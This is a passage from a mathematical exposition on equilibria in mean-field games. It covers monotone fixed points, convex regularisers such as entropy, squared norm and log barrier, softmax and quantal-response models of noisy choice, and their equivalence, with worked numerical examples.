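The theorem rules out proving convergence by contraction, but the iteration may still converge. In the left-right game, if a share of 0.7 starts on the left, all agents go right, then all go left, and so on forever. In the coordination version, the same start leads them all to go left and stay there. The theorem also requires responses to come from a finite set, so it doesn't cover softmax responses.

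### Games of imitation

The coordination version converges because the agents want to imitate each other, and in such games Tarski's theorem gives existence without requiring continuity. Outcomes can be ordered by $p$, the share of the population on the left. Going left becomes more attractive as $p$ rises, so the response is an increasing function of $p$. If agents go left when indifferent, the response is 0 for $p<\tfrac12$ and 1 for $p\ge\tfrac12$. Tarski's theorem guarantees a smallest and a largest fixed point, which here are 0 and 1. The equilibrium at ½ is not a fixed point of this function because the tie-breaking rule never selects a mixed response.

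Since the theorem permits jumps, it also covers a threshold game of imitation. Going left gives a reward of 1 if at least half the population goes left and −1 otherwise, while going right gives 0. The reward jumps by the same amount as in the game without an equilibrium, but upwards. Everyone going left and everyone going right are both equilibria. A downward jump can take the response from above $p$ to below it without equalling it, but an increasing response on $[0,1]$ must equal $p$ somewhere.

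In a longer game, the argument requires an order on policies and flows that the composed map preserves, and both sets must have the least upper bounds that Tarski's theorem requires. When the flow shifts towards higher states, the selected best response must shift towards higher actions, and the flow it produces must shift towards higher states. This is a strong restriction on rewards and transitions, and the left-right game violates it because its response is decreasing.

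Where the restriction holds, iteration works even though the map isn't a contraction. When the iteration starts from the highest possible flow, the first step can't go up, and because the map is increasing, neither can any later one. If agents select from a finite set of policies, the sequence can take only finitely many values, so it must stop at a fixed point. Every other fixed point lies below the starting flow and each later iterate, so the sequence stops at the largest one. Iterating from the lowest flow likewise reaches the smallest fixed point, and if the two are equal, the selected response has only one.

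## How a convex regulariser changes the response map

In the left-right game, perfectly rational agents all switch sides when the share of the population on the left passes one half, and at exactly one half they have many best responses. A regulariser can remove both the jump and the ties. It acts on each decision separately, so consider a single choice between finitely many actions, where action $a$ has value $q(a)$. The agent chooses action probabilities $\pi$ to maximise

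$$\langle\pi,q\rangle-\alpha\,\Omega(\pi),\qquad \langle\pi,q\rangle=\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a).$$

At $\alpha=0$ the objective is linear and every mixture of the best actions is optimal. From here on, $\alpha$ is positive.

### Convex, strictly convex, strongly convex

If $\Omega$ is continuous and convex on the simplex, the agent's problem has a solution, the solutions form a convex set, and the solution map has a closed graph by Berge's theorem. Kakutani's theorem therefore still applies, but the solution may not be unique. With two actions and $\Omega(\pi)=\max(\pi(L),\pi(R))$, an agent plays each action with probability ½ when their values differ by less than $\alpha$. If the value of left is higher by exactly $\alpha$, every probability of left between ½ and 1 is optimal.

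If $\Omega$ is strictly convex, the optimal policy is unique. At the midpoint of two different policies, the expected value is the average of their expected values, but the penalty $\Omega$ is strictly smaller than the average of their penalties. If both policies were optimal, their midpoint would be better than either, which is a contradiction. A unique response with a closed graph in a compact set is also continuous in $q$.

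A continuous response can still be extremely sensitive. Take $\Omega(\pi)=(\pi(L)-\tfrac12)^4+(\pi(R)-\tfrac12)^4$, which is strictly convex, and set $\alpha=1$. If left leads by a small amount $d$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(L)=\tfrac12+\left(\tfrac d8\right)^{1/3}.$$

A lead of 0.008 moves the probability by 0.1, and a lead a thousand times smaller moves it by 0.01. The ratio of response to lead grows without bound near a tie, so the response map is not Lipschitz. This happens because this $\Omega$ has no curvature at the even split.

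Strong convexity puts a floor under the curvature. For some $m>0$, all policies $\pi,\pi'$ and all $\theta\in[0,1]$,

$$\Omega(\theta\pi'+(1-\theta)\pi)\le\theta\,\Omega(\pi')+(1-\theta)\,\Omega(\pi)-\tfrac m2\,\theta(1-\theta)\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert^2.$$

Let $\pi$ be the response to $q$ and $\pi'$ the response to $q'$. When the values are $q$, no mixture of the two policies does better than $\pi$. Writing this out with the inequality above, dividing by $\theta$ and letting $\theta\to0$ gives

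$$\langle\pi,q\rangle-\alpha\Omega(\pi)\;\ge\;\langle\pi',q\rangle-\alpha\Omega(\pi')+\tfrac{\alpha m}2\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert^2.$$

The same holds with the roles of $(\pi,q)$ and $(\pi',q')$ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities cancels every $\Omega$ term and leaves

$$\langle\pi-\pi',\,q-q'\rangle\ge\alpha m\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert^2.$$

The left side is at most $\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert$ times the dual norm $\lVert q-q'\rVert_*$, so

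$$\lVert\pi-\pi'\rVert\le\frac1{\alpha m}\lVert q-q'\rVert_*.$$

If we measure the distance between policies by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, then the dual norm is the largest absolute difference in any action's value. For a given change in action values, doubling the temperature halves the bound on how far the policy can move.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, introduced regularisation to obtain this estimate. In their earlier work without a regulariser, they had to assume that the function an agent optimises was already strongly convex, with a Lipschitz gradient. This strong assumption fails in a finite game, because the expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and so has no curvature. The regulariser supplies the curvature, and the rewards and transition probabilities then need only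 be Lipschitz. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms*, use the same technique for several interacting populations. They treat each probability distribution over actions as a single action in a larger game, so that an agent's best response is an ordinary function again.

### The convex conjugate

The same facts have a second form, in terms of the best value that the agent can attain:

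$$V_\alpha(q)=\max_\pi\{\langle\pi,q\rangle-\alpha\Omega(\pi)\}=\alpha\,\Omega^*(q/\alpha).$$

Here $\Omega^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\Omega$, which is by definition this maximum at $\alpha=1$. The agent's response is the gradient of $V_\alpha$. To see this, write $\pi_q$ for the response to $q$. An agent facing $q'$ could still use $\pi_q$, so

$$V_\alpha(q')\ge V_\alpha(q)+\langle\pi_q,\,q'-q\rangle.$$

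Exchanging $q$ and $q'$ gives an upper bound of the same form,

$$V_\alpha(q')\le V_\alpha(q)+\langle\pi_{q'},\,q'-q\rangle.$$

Since $\pi_{q'}$ approaches $\pi_q$ as $q'$ approaches $q$, the two bounds agree to first order, and $\nabla V_\alpha(q)=\pi_q$.

For a perfectly rational agent, the attainable value is $\max_a q(a)$. Its graph has a kink wherever two actions tie for best, and the gradient jumps there from one action to the other. A strictly convex regulariser smooths the kink, so the gradient changes continuously. A strongly convex one also limits how fast the gradient can change, which is the Lipschitz bound again.

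Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, built a general theory of regularised planning on the conjugate. They use three more of its properties. Adding a constant $c$ to every action's value raises $V_\alpha$ by $c$ and leaves the response unchanged. Raising any action's value never lowers $V_\alpha$. And if $\Omega$ stays between $L$ and $U$, then

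$$\max_a q(a)-\alpha U\;\le\;V_\alpha(q)\;\le\;\max_a q(a)-\alpha L.$$

### Entropy and the softmax policy

For negative entropy, $\Omega(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, the maximisation has an explicit solution. Let

$$Z=\sum_b e^{q(b)/\alpha},\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{e^{q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}.$$

Substituting $q(a)=\alpha\log\sigma(a)+\alpha\log Z$ into the objective gives

$$\langle\pi,q\rangle-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\sigma(a)}.$$

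The last sum is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) of $\pi$ from $\sigma$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\sigma$. So the unique response is the softmax policy $\sigma$, and its value is the log-sum-exp $\alpha\log Z$. The value of any other policy is lower by $\alpha$ times its relative entropy from $\sigma$. With $n$ actions, negative entropy lies between $-\log n$ and 0, so the value of $\sigma$ exceeds $\max_a q(a)$ by at most $\alpha\log n$.

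With two actions, the better one has probability $1/(1+e^{-d/\alpha})$, where $d$ is its lead over the other. At $\alpha=0.1$, this probability is 73% for a lead of 0.1 and 99.3% for a lead of 0.5.

Negative entropy is strongly convex in the $\ell_1$ norm with $m=1$, so the Lipschitz constant is $1/\alpha$. No smaller constant works, because at a tie between two actions, raising one value by a small $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ changes the policy by almost exactly $\varepsilon/\alpha$.

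In the left-right game, going left has an advantage of $1-2s$ over going right when a share $s$ of the population goes left. Perfectly rational agents magnify small differences in this share without limit near an even split. Entropy-regularised agents with $\alpha=0.1$ go left with probability 0.55 when the share is 0.49 and 0.45 when it is 0.51, which magnifies the difference about fivefold. The factor is still about five for shares of 0.499 and 0.501.

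### Carrying the response through time

In a game with several time steps, the agent pays the penalty in every state it visits. Fix a flow $\mu$, and let $V_t(x)$ be the most that an agent in state $x$ at time $t$ can still expect to collect, net of penalties. The backward recursion from the unregularised game needs only one change, with a regularised maximum in place of the ordinary one:

$$Q_t(x,a)=r(x,a,\mu_t)+\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t)\,V_{t+1}(x'),$$

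$$V_t(x)=\max_{\pi}\{\langle\pi,Q_t(x,\cdot)\rangle-\alpha\Omega(\pi)\},$$

starting from $Q_{T-1}(x,a)=r(x,a,\mu_{T-1})$. For negative entropy this is the soft Bellman recursion,

$$V_t(x)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(x,a)/\alpha},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid x)=e^{(Q_t(x,a)-V_t(x))/\alpha}.$$

The problem can be solved one state at a time because the penalty in each state depends only on the action probabilities chosen there, and because a higher future value never lowers the value of an earlier decision.

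The response is now unique in every state at every time, including states that no agent reaches. In the left-right game, where any choice at time 1 is optimal without regularisation, an entropy-regularised agent picks each action there with probability ½. The entropy term adds $\alpha\log2$ to the value of each side, which cancels when the agent compares the two sides at time 0.

The entropy bonus from later choices doesn't always cancel when an agent compares its current options. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In the left room one action earns 0 and the other is ruinous, while in the right room both actions earn 0. The ordinary value of each room is 0. The soft value is practically 0 on the left but $\alpha\log2$ on the right, because the agent earns entropy by randomising between two harmless actions. The agent therefore goes right with probability about 2/3 at every temperature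 $\alpha$ low enough for the ruinous action to be negligible.

Cui and Koeppl also study a simpler rule that computes the ordinary action values, with a hard maximum at each step, and applies softmax only when choosing an action. They call the result a Boltzmann policy. An agent using this policy would choose each room with probability ½. Both rules are continuous and approach perfect rationality as $\alpha\to0$, but only the soft recursion solves the entropy-regularised planning problem.

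### An equilibrium at every temperature

Because the response is unique, the composed map $\Psi\circ\Phi$ from flows to flows is an ordinary function. If the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the population's distribution, the action values and the population map $\Psi$ are continuous too, as in the unregularised game. The regulariser also makes the response continuous in the action values, so $\Psi\circ\Phi$ is continuous. Since the set of flows is compact and convex, Brouwer's theorem implies that $\Psi\circ\Phi$ maps some flow to itself.

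Cui and Koeppl prove existence in this way for entropy-regularised agents and for Boltzmann policies, at every $\alpha>0$. The same argument works for any continuous, strictly convex $\Omega$. For perfectly rational agents, the map on flows could have non-convex values, so the proof had to work with policies or state-action flows. The regularised map avoids that problem because it has only one value at each point.

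The stationary case also becomes simpler. Geist and colleagues show that with discounting, the regularised recursion is a contraction for any fixed environment, so each population distribution $\mu$ has a unique regularised optimal policy. If the population follows that policy for one step, the resulting distribution is a continuous function of $\mu$, so by Brouwer's theorem some $\mu$ is mapped to itself. This avoids solving for the stationary distributions of each policy. Aydın and Başar use a similar one-step update in their algorithms.

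Kakutani's theorem already shows that a finite game with continuous data has an equilibrium, so regularisation adds little to the existence result. It does provide a continuous response map that can be iterated, with an explicit bound on the map's sensitivity when the rewards and transitions are Lipschitz. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique. At $\alpha=0.1$, the coordination version of the left-right game still has three equilibria, with shares of about 0.00005, ½ and 0.99995 on the left.

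### Four regularisers

The choice of $\Omega$ determines which actions agents use and how quickly they abandon bad ones. The table gives the response for four regularisers, where $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The last two columns give the probability of the worse of two actions at $\alpha=0.1$, when the better one leads by 0.2 and by 1. For relative entropy, the prior gives the worse action a probability of 0.8.

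| Regulariser | $\Omega(\pi)$ | Response $\pi(a)$ | Lead 0.2 | Lead 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | $\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ | proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$ | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| Relative entropy to a prior $\bar\pi$ | $\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$ | proportional to $\bar\pi(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$ | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| Squared Euclidean norm | $\tfrac12\sum_a\pi(a)^2$ | $\max(q(a)/\alpha+c,\,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
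| Log barrier | $-\sum_a\log\pi(a)$ | $\alpha/(c-q(a))$ | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Whether an action can have probability zero depends on the slope of $\Omega$ at the edge of the simplex. The derivative of $\pi\log\pi$ tends to minus infinity as $\pi\to0$, so an agent who has dropped an action always gains by giving it a little probability, however bad the action is. The derivative of $\tfrac12\pi^2$ tends to 0, so the agent drops an action if its disadvantage is large enough. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, call regularisers like the first steep. They show that a steep regulariser keeps every action in use, whereas one that is steep nowhere can produce every policy in the simplex, including deterministic ones.

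With the squared norm, the response is the point of the simplex closest to $q/\alpha$. Geist and colleagues call it sparsemax. With two actions, the better one gets probability $\tfrac12(1+d/\alpha)$ when its lead $d$ is less than $\alpha$, and probability 1 otherwise.

This makes a visible difference in the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating. Under the squared norm with $\alpha\le1$, everyone defects, exactly as in the unregularised game. Under entropy, a share $1/(1+e^{1/\alpha})$ cooperates at every temperature, which is about 12% at $\alpha=0.5$. (The average reward is three times that share, so these agents earn 0.36 on average where perfectly rational ones earn 0.)

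Relative entropy measures the departure from a prior policy $\bar\pi$, which must give every action positive probability. If the prior is uniform, the penalty differs from negative entropy only by the constant $\log n$, and the response is the ordinary softmax. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) gives the corresponding value, a log-sum-exp weighted by the prior:

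$$V_\alpha(q)=\alpha\log\sum_a\bar\pi(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, behaviour approaches the prior. Guan, Zhou and colleagues use this effect to steer a population in *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games*. They imagine a coordinator who wants a certain group behaviour but doesn't know the agents' rewards. Forcing everyone to follow one policy would ignore those rewards, so the coordinator supplies the prior and lets agents depart from it subject to a penalty. In the left-right game, with a prior of 0.8 on left, the equilibrium share on the left is about 0.72 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.56 at $\alpha=0.1$.

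The log barrier is infinite when any action has probability zero, so it falls outside Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's definition, which requires continuity on the whole simplex. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) allows infinite values for the penalty, which it interprets as a "control cost". The existence proof still holds for the log barrier. While the action values stay in a bounded range, the formula in the table keeps all probabilities above a fixed positive number, so the problem can be restricted to a slightly smaller simplex on which the log barrier is continuous.

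Log-barrier agents choose bad actions far more often than softmax agents do. As the value gap $d$ between two actions grows, the probability of the worse one falls roughly like $\alpha/d$ under a log barrier of weight $\alpha$, but exponentially under entropy. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* tests the log barrier numerically and finds that iterating the composed map converges much as it does with entropy. Its convergence theorem assumes strong convexity, but the paper reports that the algorithms also perform well with regularisers that are only strictly convex.

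The same temperature $\alpha$ smooths the response by different amounts under different regularisers. At a tie between two actions, the probability of one rises with its lead at a rate of $1/(2\alpha)$ under the squared norm, $1/(4\alpha)$ under entropy and $1/(8\alpha)$ under the log barrier. Differences between regularisers at equal temperature therefore partly reflect how each is scaled.

### Jumps in the rewards remain

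A regulariser makes the response continuous in the action values. If the values themselves jump as the population changes, the composed map still jumps. Recall the threshold game, in which going left earns 1 if at most half the population goes left and −1 otherwise, while going right earns 0. Softmax agents respond to a share $p$ on the left by going left with probability

$$\frac1{1+e^{-1/\alpha}}\ \text{ if } p\le\tfrac12,\qquad \frac1{1+e^{1/\alpha}}\ \text{ if } p>\tfrac12.$$

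The first number is above one half and the second is below it, so neither is a fixed point of the response map. They are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\alpha=1$, and 0.525 and 0.475 at $\alpha=10$. They approach each other as the temperature rises but never meet, so the game has no equilibrium at any temperature. It also has none when the regulariser is the squared norm or the log barrier, for the same reason.

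A high temperature makes the failure less serious from the agents' point of view. At $\alpha=10$, if the population splits evenly, an agent can raise its reward net of the penalty by only 0.0125, but the exploitability of the even split in terms of the original reward is still ½. The regulariser makes agents care less about the reward, but the reward is still discontinuous.

An uneven prior can restore an equilibrium by moving behaviour away from the threshold. Suppose the regulariser is relative entropy to a prior that puts probability 0.2 on left, with $\alpha=1$. When the share going left is at most one half, agents go left with probability 0.40. This is also below one half, so a share of 0.40 is an equilibrium. When $\alpha$ is below about 0.72, the response exceeds one half again and the equilibrium disappears. Existence here therefore depends on the temperature and the prior, whereas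 with continuous rewards an equilibrium exists for every temperature and prior.

### When mixing is costly

So far the penalty has been convex, so a mix of policies is penalised no more than those policies are on average. Suppose instead that agents in the left-right game incur a penalty of $\kappa\,\pi(L)\,\pi(R)$ at time 0, with $\kappa>0$, perhaps because an agent who might go either way has to prepare for both. This penalty is concave, with a value of zero for a deterministic policy and its maximum at an even mix.

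If a share $s$ of the population goes left, an agent who goes left with probability $y$ gets

$$-sy-(1-s)(1-y)-\kappa\,y(1-y).$$

This is strictly convex in $y$, so only $y=0$ and $y=1$ can be optimal. The best response is to go left if $s<\tfrac12$ and right if $s>\tfrac12$. If $s=\tfrac12$, either side is optimal but mixing is not. No common policy is a best response to itself. If everyone goes left, each agent prefers right, and if everyone goes right, each agent prefers left. If everyone mixes evenly, each agent could gain $\kappa/4$ by committing to one side. For $\kappa$ up to 4, $\kappa/4$ is also the lowest exploitability of any common policy, so even mixing is still a good approximate equilibrium when the penalty on mixing is small.

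Now let half the agents always go left and the other half always go right. Each agent has a crowding penalty of ½ and no mixing penalty. Switching sides would leave an agent's penalty unchanged, and mixing would increase it, so no agent can do better by changing its policy. This is therefore an equilibrium of the population, even though the agents follow different policies.

Individual best responses at $s=\tfrac12$ form the set $\{0,1\}$, which isn't convex. But if a continuum of agents each pick one of the two, any share from 0 to 1 can choose left. The set of possible aggregate responses is then the interval $[0,1]$, which is convex, so Kakutani's theorem applies. In 1973 David Schmeidler used this effect to prove that a game with a continuum of players, finitely many actions and payoffs that depend on others only through their average behaviour has an equilibrium in which almost every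 player uses a deterministic strategy. Andreu Mas-Colell's 1984 reformulation defines an equilibrium as a joint distribution of players' characteristics and actions, concentrated on pairs where the action is optimal for a player with those characteristics given the overall distribution of actions.

The idea extends to games with several time steps and any continuous penalty on policies, convex or not. Each best policy against a fixed flow $\mu$ determines the flow that a single agent would follow while the rest of the population stays at $\mu$. The weighted averages of these individual flows form a convex set, and the map from $\mu$ to this set has a closed graph. By Kakutani's theorem, some $\mu$ belongs to its own set. The weights that produce this $\mu$ are the fractions of the population using each policy, and every policy in use is a best response.

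An equilibrium can mean either a common policy that is a best response to its own flow, or a distribution of policies that are all best responses to the flow they jointly produce. The difference hardly matters for perfectly rational agents, because averaging the occupation measures of the policies in use and dividing by the state probabilities gives a common policy with the same flow. That policy is also optimal, since the reward is linear in the occupation measure. Under a strictly convex regulariser, the best response is unique, so all agents use the same policy.

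With a penalty on mixing, the same averaging turns the half-and-half population into one where every agent mixes evenly. The flow is unchanged, but each agent now incurs a penalty of $\kappa/4$ and has an incentive to deviate. A proof that no common policy is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the population has no stable state. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* assumes from the start that all agents follow identical policies. So do Guan and colleagues, who accept that this generally reduces performance somewhat but adopt it because it is simple and robust.

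## Noisy choice and limited foresight

Regularised agents know the value of every action and randomise because the penalty gives them a reason to. People more often vary their choices because they misjudge their options. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces models of such mistakes to psychologists who asked subjects which of two lights was brighter. The subjects seldom erred when the difference was large, but their answers became closer to random as the difference shrank.

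In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought this idea into game theory. Each player sees the expected payoff of every action with a random error, picks whichever looks best, and assumes that the others do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, the choice probabilities that players expect of each other match those their noisy choices produce. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and fitted the model to data from laboratory games.

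Errors can have large effects because players react to each other's errors. Goeree and colleagues mention the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims. If both are perfectly rational, they make the lowest possible claim. In some versions, almost all claims in the quantal response equilibrium are near the maximum.

### Why a noise density guarantees an equilibrium

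Consider a single decision in which action $a$ has value $q(a)$ and the agent sees $q(a)+\varepsilon(a)$. It chooses $a$ with probability

$$P_a(q)=\Pr\left[q(a)+\varepsilon(a)>q(b)+\varepsilon(b)\ \text{ for all } b\ne a\right].$$

Suppose the errors have a joint density that doesn't depend on $q$. Fix one draw of the errors and let $q_n\to q$. If one action looks strictly best under $q$, it also looks best under $q_n$ for large $n$, so the choice stays the same. This argument can fail only for draws that produce an exact tie, which have probability zero because the errors have a density. The choice probabilities therefore converge, so $P$ is continuous.

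In a mean-field game each agent draws its own errors, so $P_a$ is also the share of agents in a given state who take action $a$. If rewards and transitions are continuous in the population's distribution, the map from policies to policies is continuous, and an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem. The theorem requires the set of policies to be convex, which it always is, but it doesn't require the agents' preferences to be convex. In the left-right game with a penalty on mixing, no common policy was a best response to itself. Suppose instead that each agent compares "always left" with "always right" and misjudges each by an independent error from the same distribution. Every agent then commits to one side and avoids the mixing penalty, and the errors split the population evenly.

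The proof fails if the errors have no density. Suppose agents in the ordinary left-right game overrate left by 0.2 with probability 0.2 and underrate it by 0.2 with probability 0.8. The true advantage of left is $1-2s$ when a share $s$ goes left. Left looks better to everyone if $s<0.4$, to 20% of agents if $0.4<s<0.6$, and to nobody if $s>0.6$. The resulting shares are 1, 0.2 and 0, and each lies outside the range of $s$ that produces it. At $s=0.4$, the 80% who underrate left are indifferent, and an equilibrium exists only if they go left with probability ¼. The response is set-valued again, so the existence proof needs Kakutani's theorem.

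One error distribution leads to the softmax policy. Let the errors be independent with the Gumbel distribution function $F(x)=\exp(-e^{-x/\alpha})$. If the error on $a$ is $x$, every other error must be below $x+q(a)-q(b)$, so

$$P_a(q)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-x/\alpha}}{\alpha}\exp\left(-e^{-x/\alpha}\sum_b e^{(q(b)-q(a))/\alpha}\right)dx=\frac{1}{\sum_b e^{(q(b)-q(a))/\alpha}}.$$

Here the temperature is the scale of the agents' errors. Other error distributions give different choice probabilities. With two actions, if the difference between the errors is uniform on $[-\alpha,\alpha]$, the probability of choosing an action is linear in its lead over the other until it reaches 0 or 1, as it is under the squared-norm regulariser.

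### Errors that can explain anything

The existence proof works for implausible errors too. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that some error distribution can account for any behaviour in any normal-form game. A construction by Goeree and colleagues shows how, and it carries over to the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Suppose agents see the value of defecting correctly, but their error on cooperating is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, yet 90% of the population cooperates.

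If the errors are independent and identically distributed across actions, this can't happen, because agents never choose the worse of two actions more often than the better one. Goeree and colleagues also propose restricting the response directly. In their "regular" equilibrium, the response is continuous, gives every action positive probability, raises an action's probability when its value rises, and gives better actions higher probability than worse ones. Of these four conditions, existence requires only continuity.

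This definition also covers responses that don't come from additive errors. Under the rule of the psychologist Duncan Luce, agents choose each action with probability proportional to its payoff, which must be positive. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply it to a choice between a location that pays $V-p$ when others go there with probability $p$ and another that always pays ½. The equilibrium condition is

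$$p=\frac{V-p}{V-p+\tfrac12},$$

which gives $p=\tfrac12$ for $V=1$ and $p=\tfrac23$ for $V=\tfrac53$. Adding a constant to both payoffs changes these probabilities. Additive errors and penalties on the policy both lead to choices that depend only on payoff differences, so neither can reproduce Luce's rule.

Real populations also contain careful and careless people. *Quantal Response* studies populations in which agents have different error distributions. When there are enough actions, no independent and identically distributed errors reproduce the population's average response. For a single decision, this doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists, because an average of finitely many continuous responses is continuous. In a game with several steps, careful and careless agents may end up in different states, so the model has to include each agent's type in that agent's state.

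### When noise is equivalent to a convex penalty

For a single decision, noisy choice is equivalent to maximising expected value minus a convex penalty. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved this for all errors with a strictly positive density for which $P$ is continuously differentiable. For every such error distribution, there is a strictly convex $\Omega$ with

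$$P(q)=\arg\max_\pi\{\langle\pi,q\rangle-\Omega(\pi)\}.$$

The proof uses agents who are almost indifferent between two actions, $a$ and $b$. If $b$ becomes slightly more valuable, the agents who switch from $a$ to $b$ are those who barely preferred $a$ to $b$ and preferred both to every other action. If $a$ becomes more valuable by the same amount instead, the agents who switch from $b$ to $a$ are those who barely preferred $b$ to $a$ and preferred both to every other action. To first order, the two groups are the same size. Hence $\partial P_a/\partial q(b)=\partial P_b/\partial q(a)$, so $P$ is the gradient of some function $W$. Raising one action's value lowers the probability of every other action, which makes $W$ convex. The penalty $\Omega$ is the convex conjugate of $W$, so the agent who maximises expected value minus $\Omega$ chooses $\nabla W(q)=P(q)$.

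When the errors have finite means, $W$ is the expected value of the best-looking option, errors included:

$$W(q)=\mathbb E\left[\max_a\,(q(a)+\varepsilon(a))\right].$$

For Gumbel errors shifted to have mean zero, this is the log-sum-exp $\alpha\log\sum_a e^{q(a)/\alpha}$.

The converse is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more actions, no error distribution gives the same choices as the log barrier. At temperature 1, log-barrier agents choose action $i$ with probability $C_i=1/(c-q_i)$, where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Differentiating that sum gives $\partial c/\partial q_j=C_j^2/\sum_l C_l^2$, so for two different actions

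$$-\frac{\partial C_i}{\partial q_j}=\frac{C_i^2C_j^2}{\sum_l C_l^2}.$$

Differentiating again with respect to the value of a third action $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2C_i}{\partial q_j\,\partial q_k}=\frac{2C_i^2C_j^2C_k^2}{\left(\sum_l C_l^2\right)^2}\left(C_i+C_j+C_k-\frac{\sum_l C_l^3}{\sum_l C_l^2}\right).$$

If the choices came from errors with a positive density, this would have to be positive, because $-\partial C_i/\partial q_j$ would measure how many agents are on the borderline between $i$ and $j$, and making $k$ more attractive can only remove agents from that borderline. But if the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three unlikely actions, the bracket is $0.3-0.346/0.52\approx-0.37$. Raising the value of $k$ takes probability mainly from the most likely action, and the log barrier then makes agents more sensitive to differences between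 $i$ and $j$.

With three actions, the first three terms in the bracket sum to 1 and the last is below 1, so the bracket is always positive. By a criterion that Hofbauer and Sandholm cite, some error distribution then matches the log barrier, but its tails are very heavy. Even with two actions, the probability of choosing the worse one falls only like $1/d$ as the payoff gap $d$ grows, so the difference between the errors has no finite mean. McKelvey and Palfrey's model, as Goeree and colleagues restate it, requires errors with mean zero, so it excludes this case.

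This doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists, because the log-barrier response is continuous. But with four or more actions, a modeller can't justify the log barrier as a description of people who misperceive payoffs.

### Three ways to value later choices

In a game with several steps, the value of an action now depends on what the agent expects to do later. Eich and colleagues compare three ways of calculating it, and in each the agent applies softmax to the resulting action values. The first uses the policy's own values $Q^\pi$, which count each later state as worth what the policy earns there on average:

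$$V^\pi_t(x)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid x)\,Q^\pi_t(x,a).$$

The second uses the optimal values $Q^*$, which come from the recursion with an ordinary maximum. The third uses the soft values $Q^\alpha$, where a log-sum-exp replaces that maximum.

Write $\sigma_\alpha$ for softmax at temperature $\alpha$ and $Q(\mu)$ for action values against the flow $\mu$. The three equilibrium conditions are

$$\pi=\sigma_\alpha\big(Q^\pi(\Psi(\pi))\big),\qquad \pi=\sigma_\alpha\big(Q^*(\Psi(\pi))\big),\qquad \pi=\sigma_\alpha\big(Q^\alpha(\Psi(\pi))\big).$$

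An agent that uses the policy's own values $Q^\pi$ expects to make mistakes later and allows for the reward it will lose. An agent that uses the optimal values $Q^*$ makes mistakes now but expects none later, which gives the Boltzmann policy of Cui and Koeppl. The entropy-regularised agent uses the soft values $Q^\alpha$. These also fit an agent whose "errors" are real payoffs, such as passing moods or private costs, because the expected value of the best option is then the log-sum-exp. So the equivalence of noise and penalties cited in *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* extends to the total reward of a multi-step game only if the noise counts as part of the reward.

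In the left-right game, the three methods agree at every temperature because the action at time 1 has no effect. They differ when some states offer more harmless choices than others. Take the earlier choice between two rooms, where both actions on the right are harmless but only one on the left is, and let the bad action earn −1 instead of being ruinous. The agent goes right with these probabilities:

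| Action values | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own, $Q^\pi$ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Optimal, $Q^*$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft, $Q^\alpha$ | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Cui and Koeppl had already shown existence for the second and third notions. For the first, Eich and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists at every positive temperature if rewards and transitions are continuous in the population's distribution. The flow $\Psi(\pi)$ is continuous in the policy, the values $Q^\pi$ are continuous in the policy and the flow, and softmax is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies to the composition.

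The policy also appears inside $Q^\pi$. With a finite horizon this creates no circularity, because the values at time $t$ depend only on the policy at later times. For a fixed flow, one can compute the policy backward from the last step, and the solution is unique. In a stationary game, the policy depends on itself through its values, and the recursion need not be a contraction. Improving an action can even lower the value of the state. At $\alpha=1$, two actions worth 3 and 0 give the agent 2.86 on average. Raising the worse one to 0.5 reduces the average to 2.81, because the agent picks that action more often.

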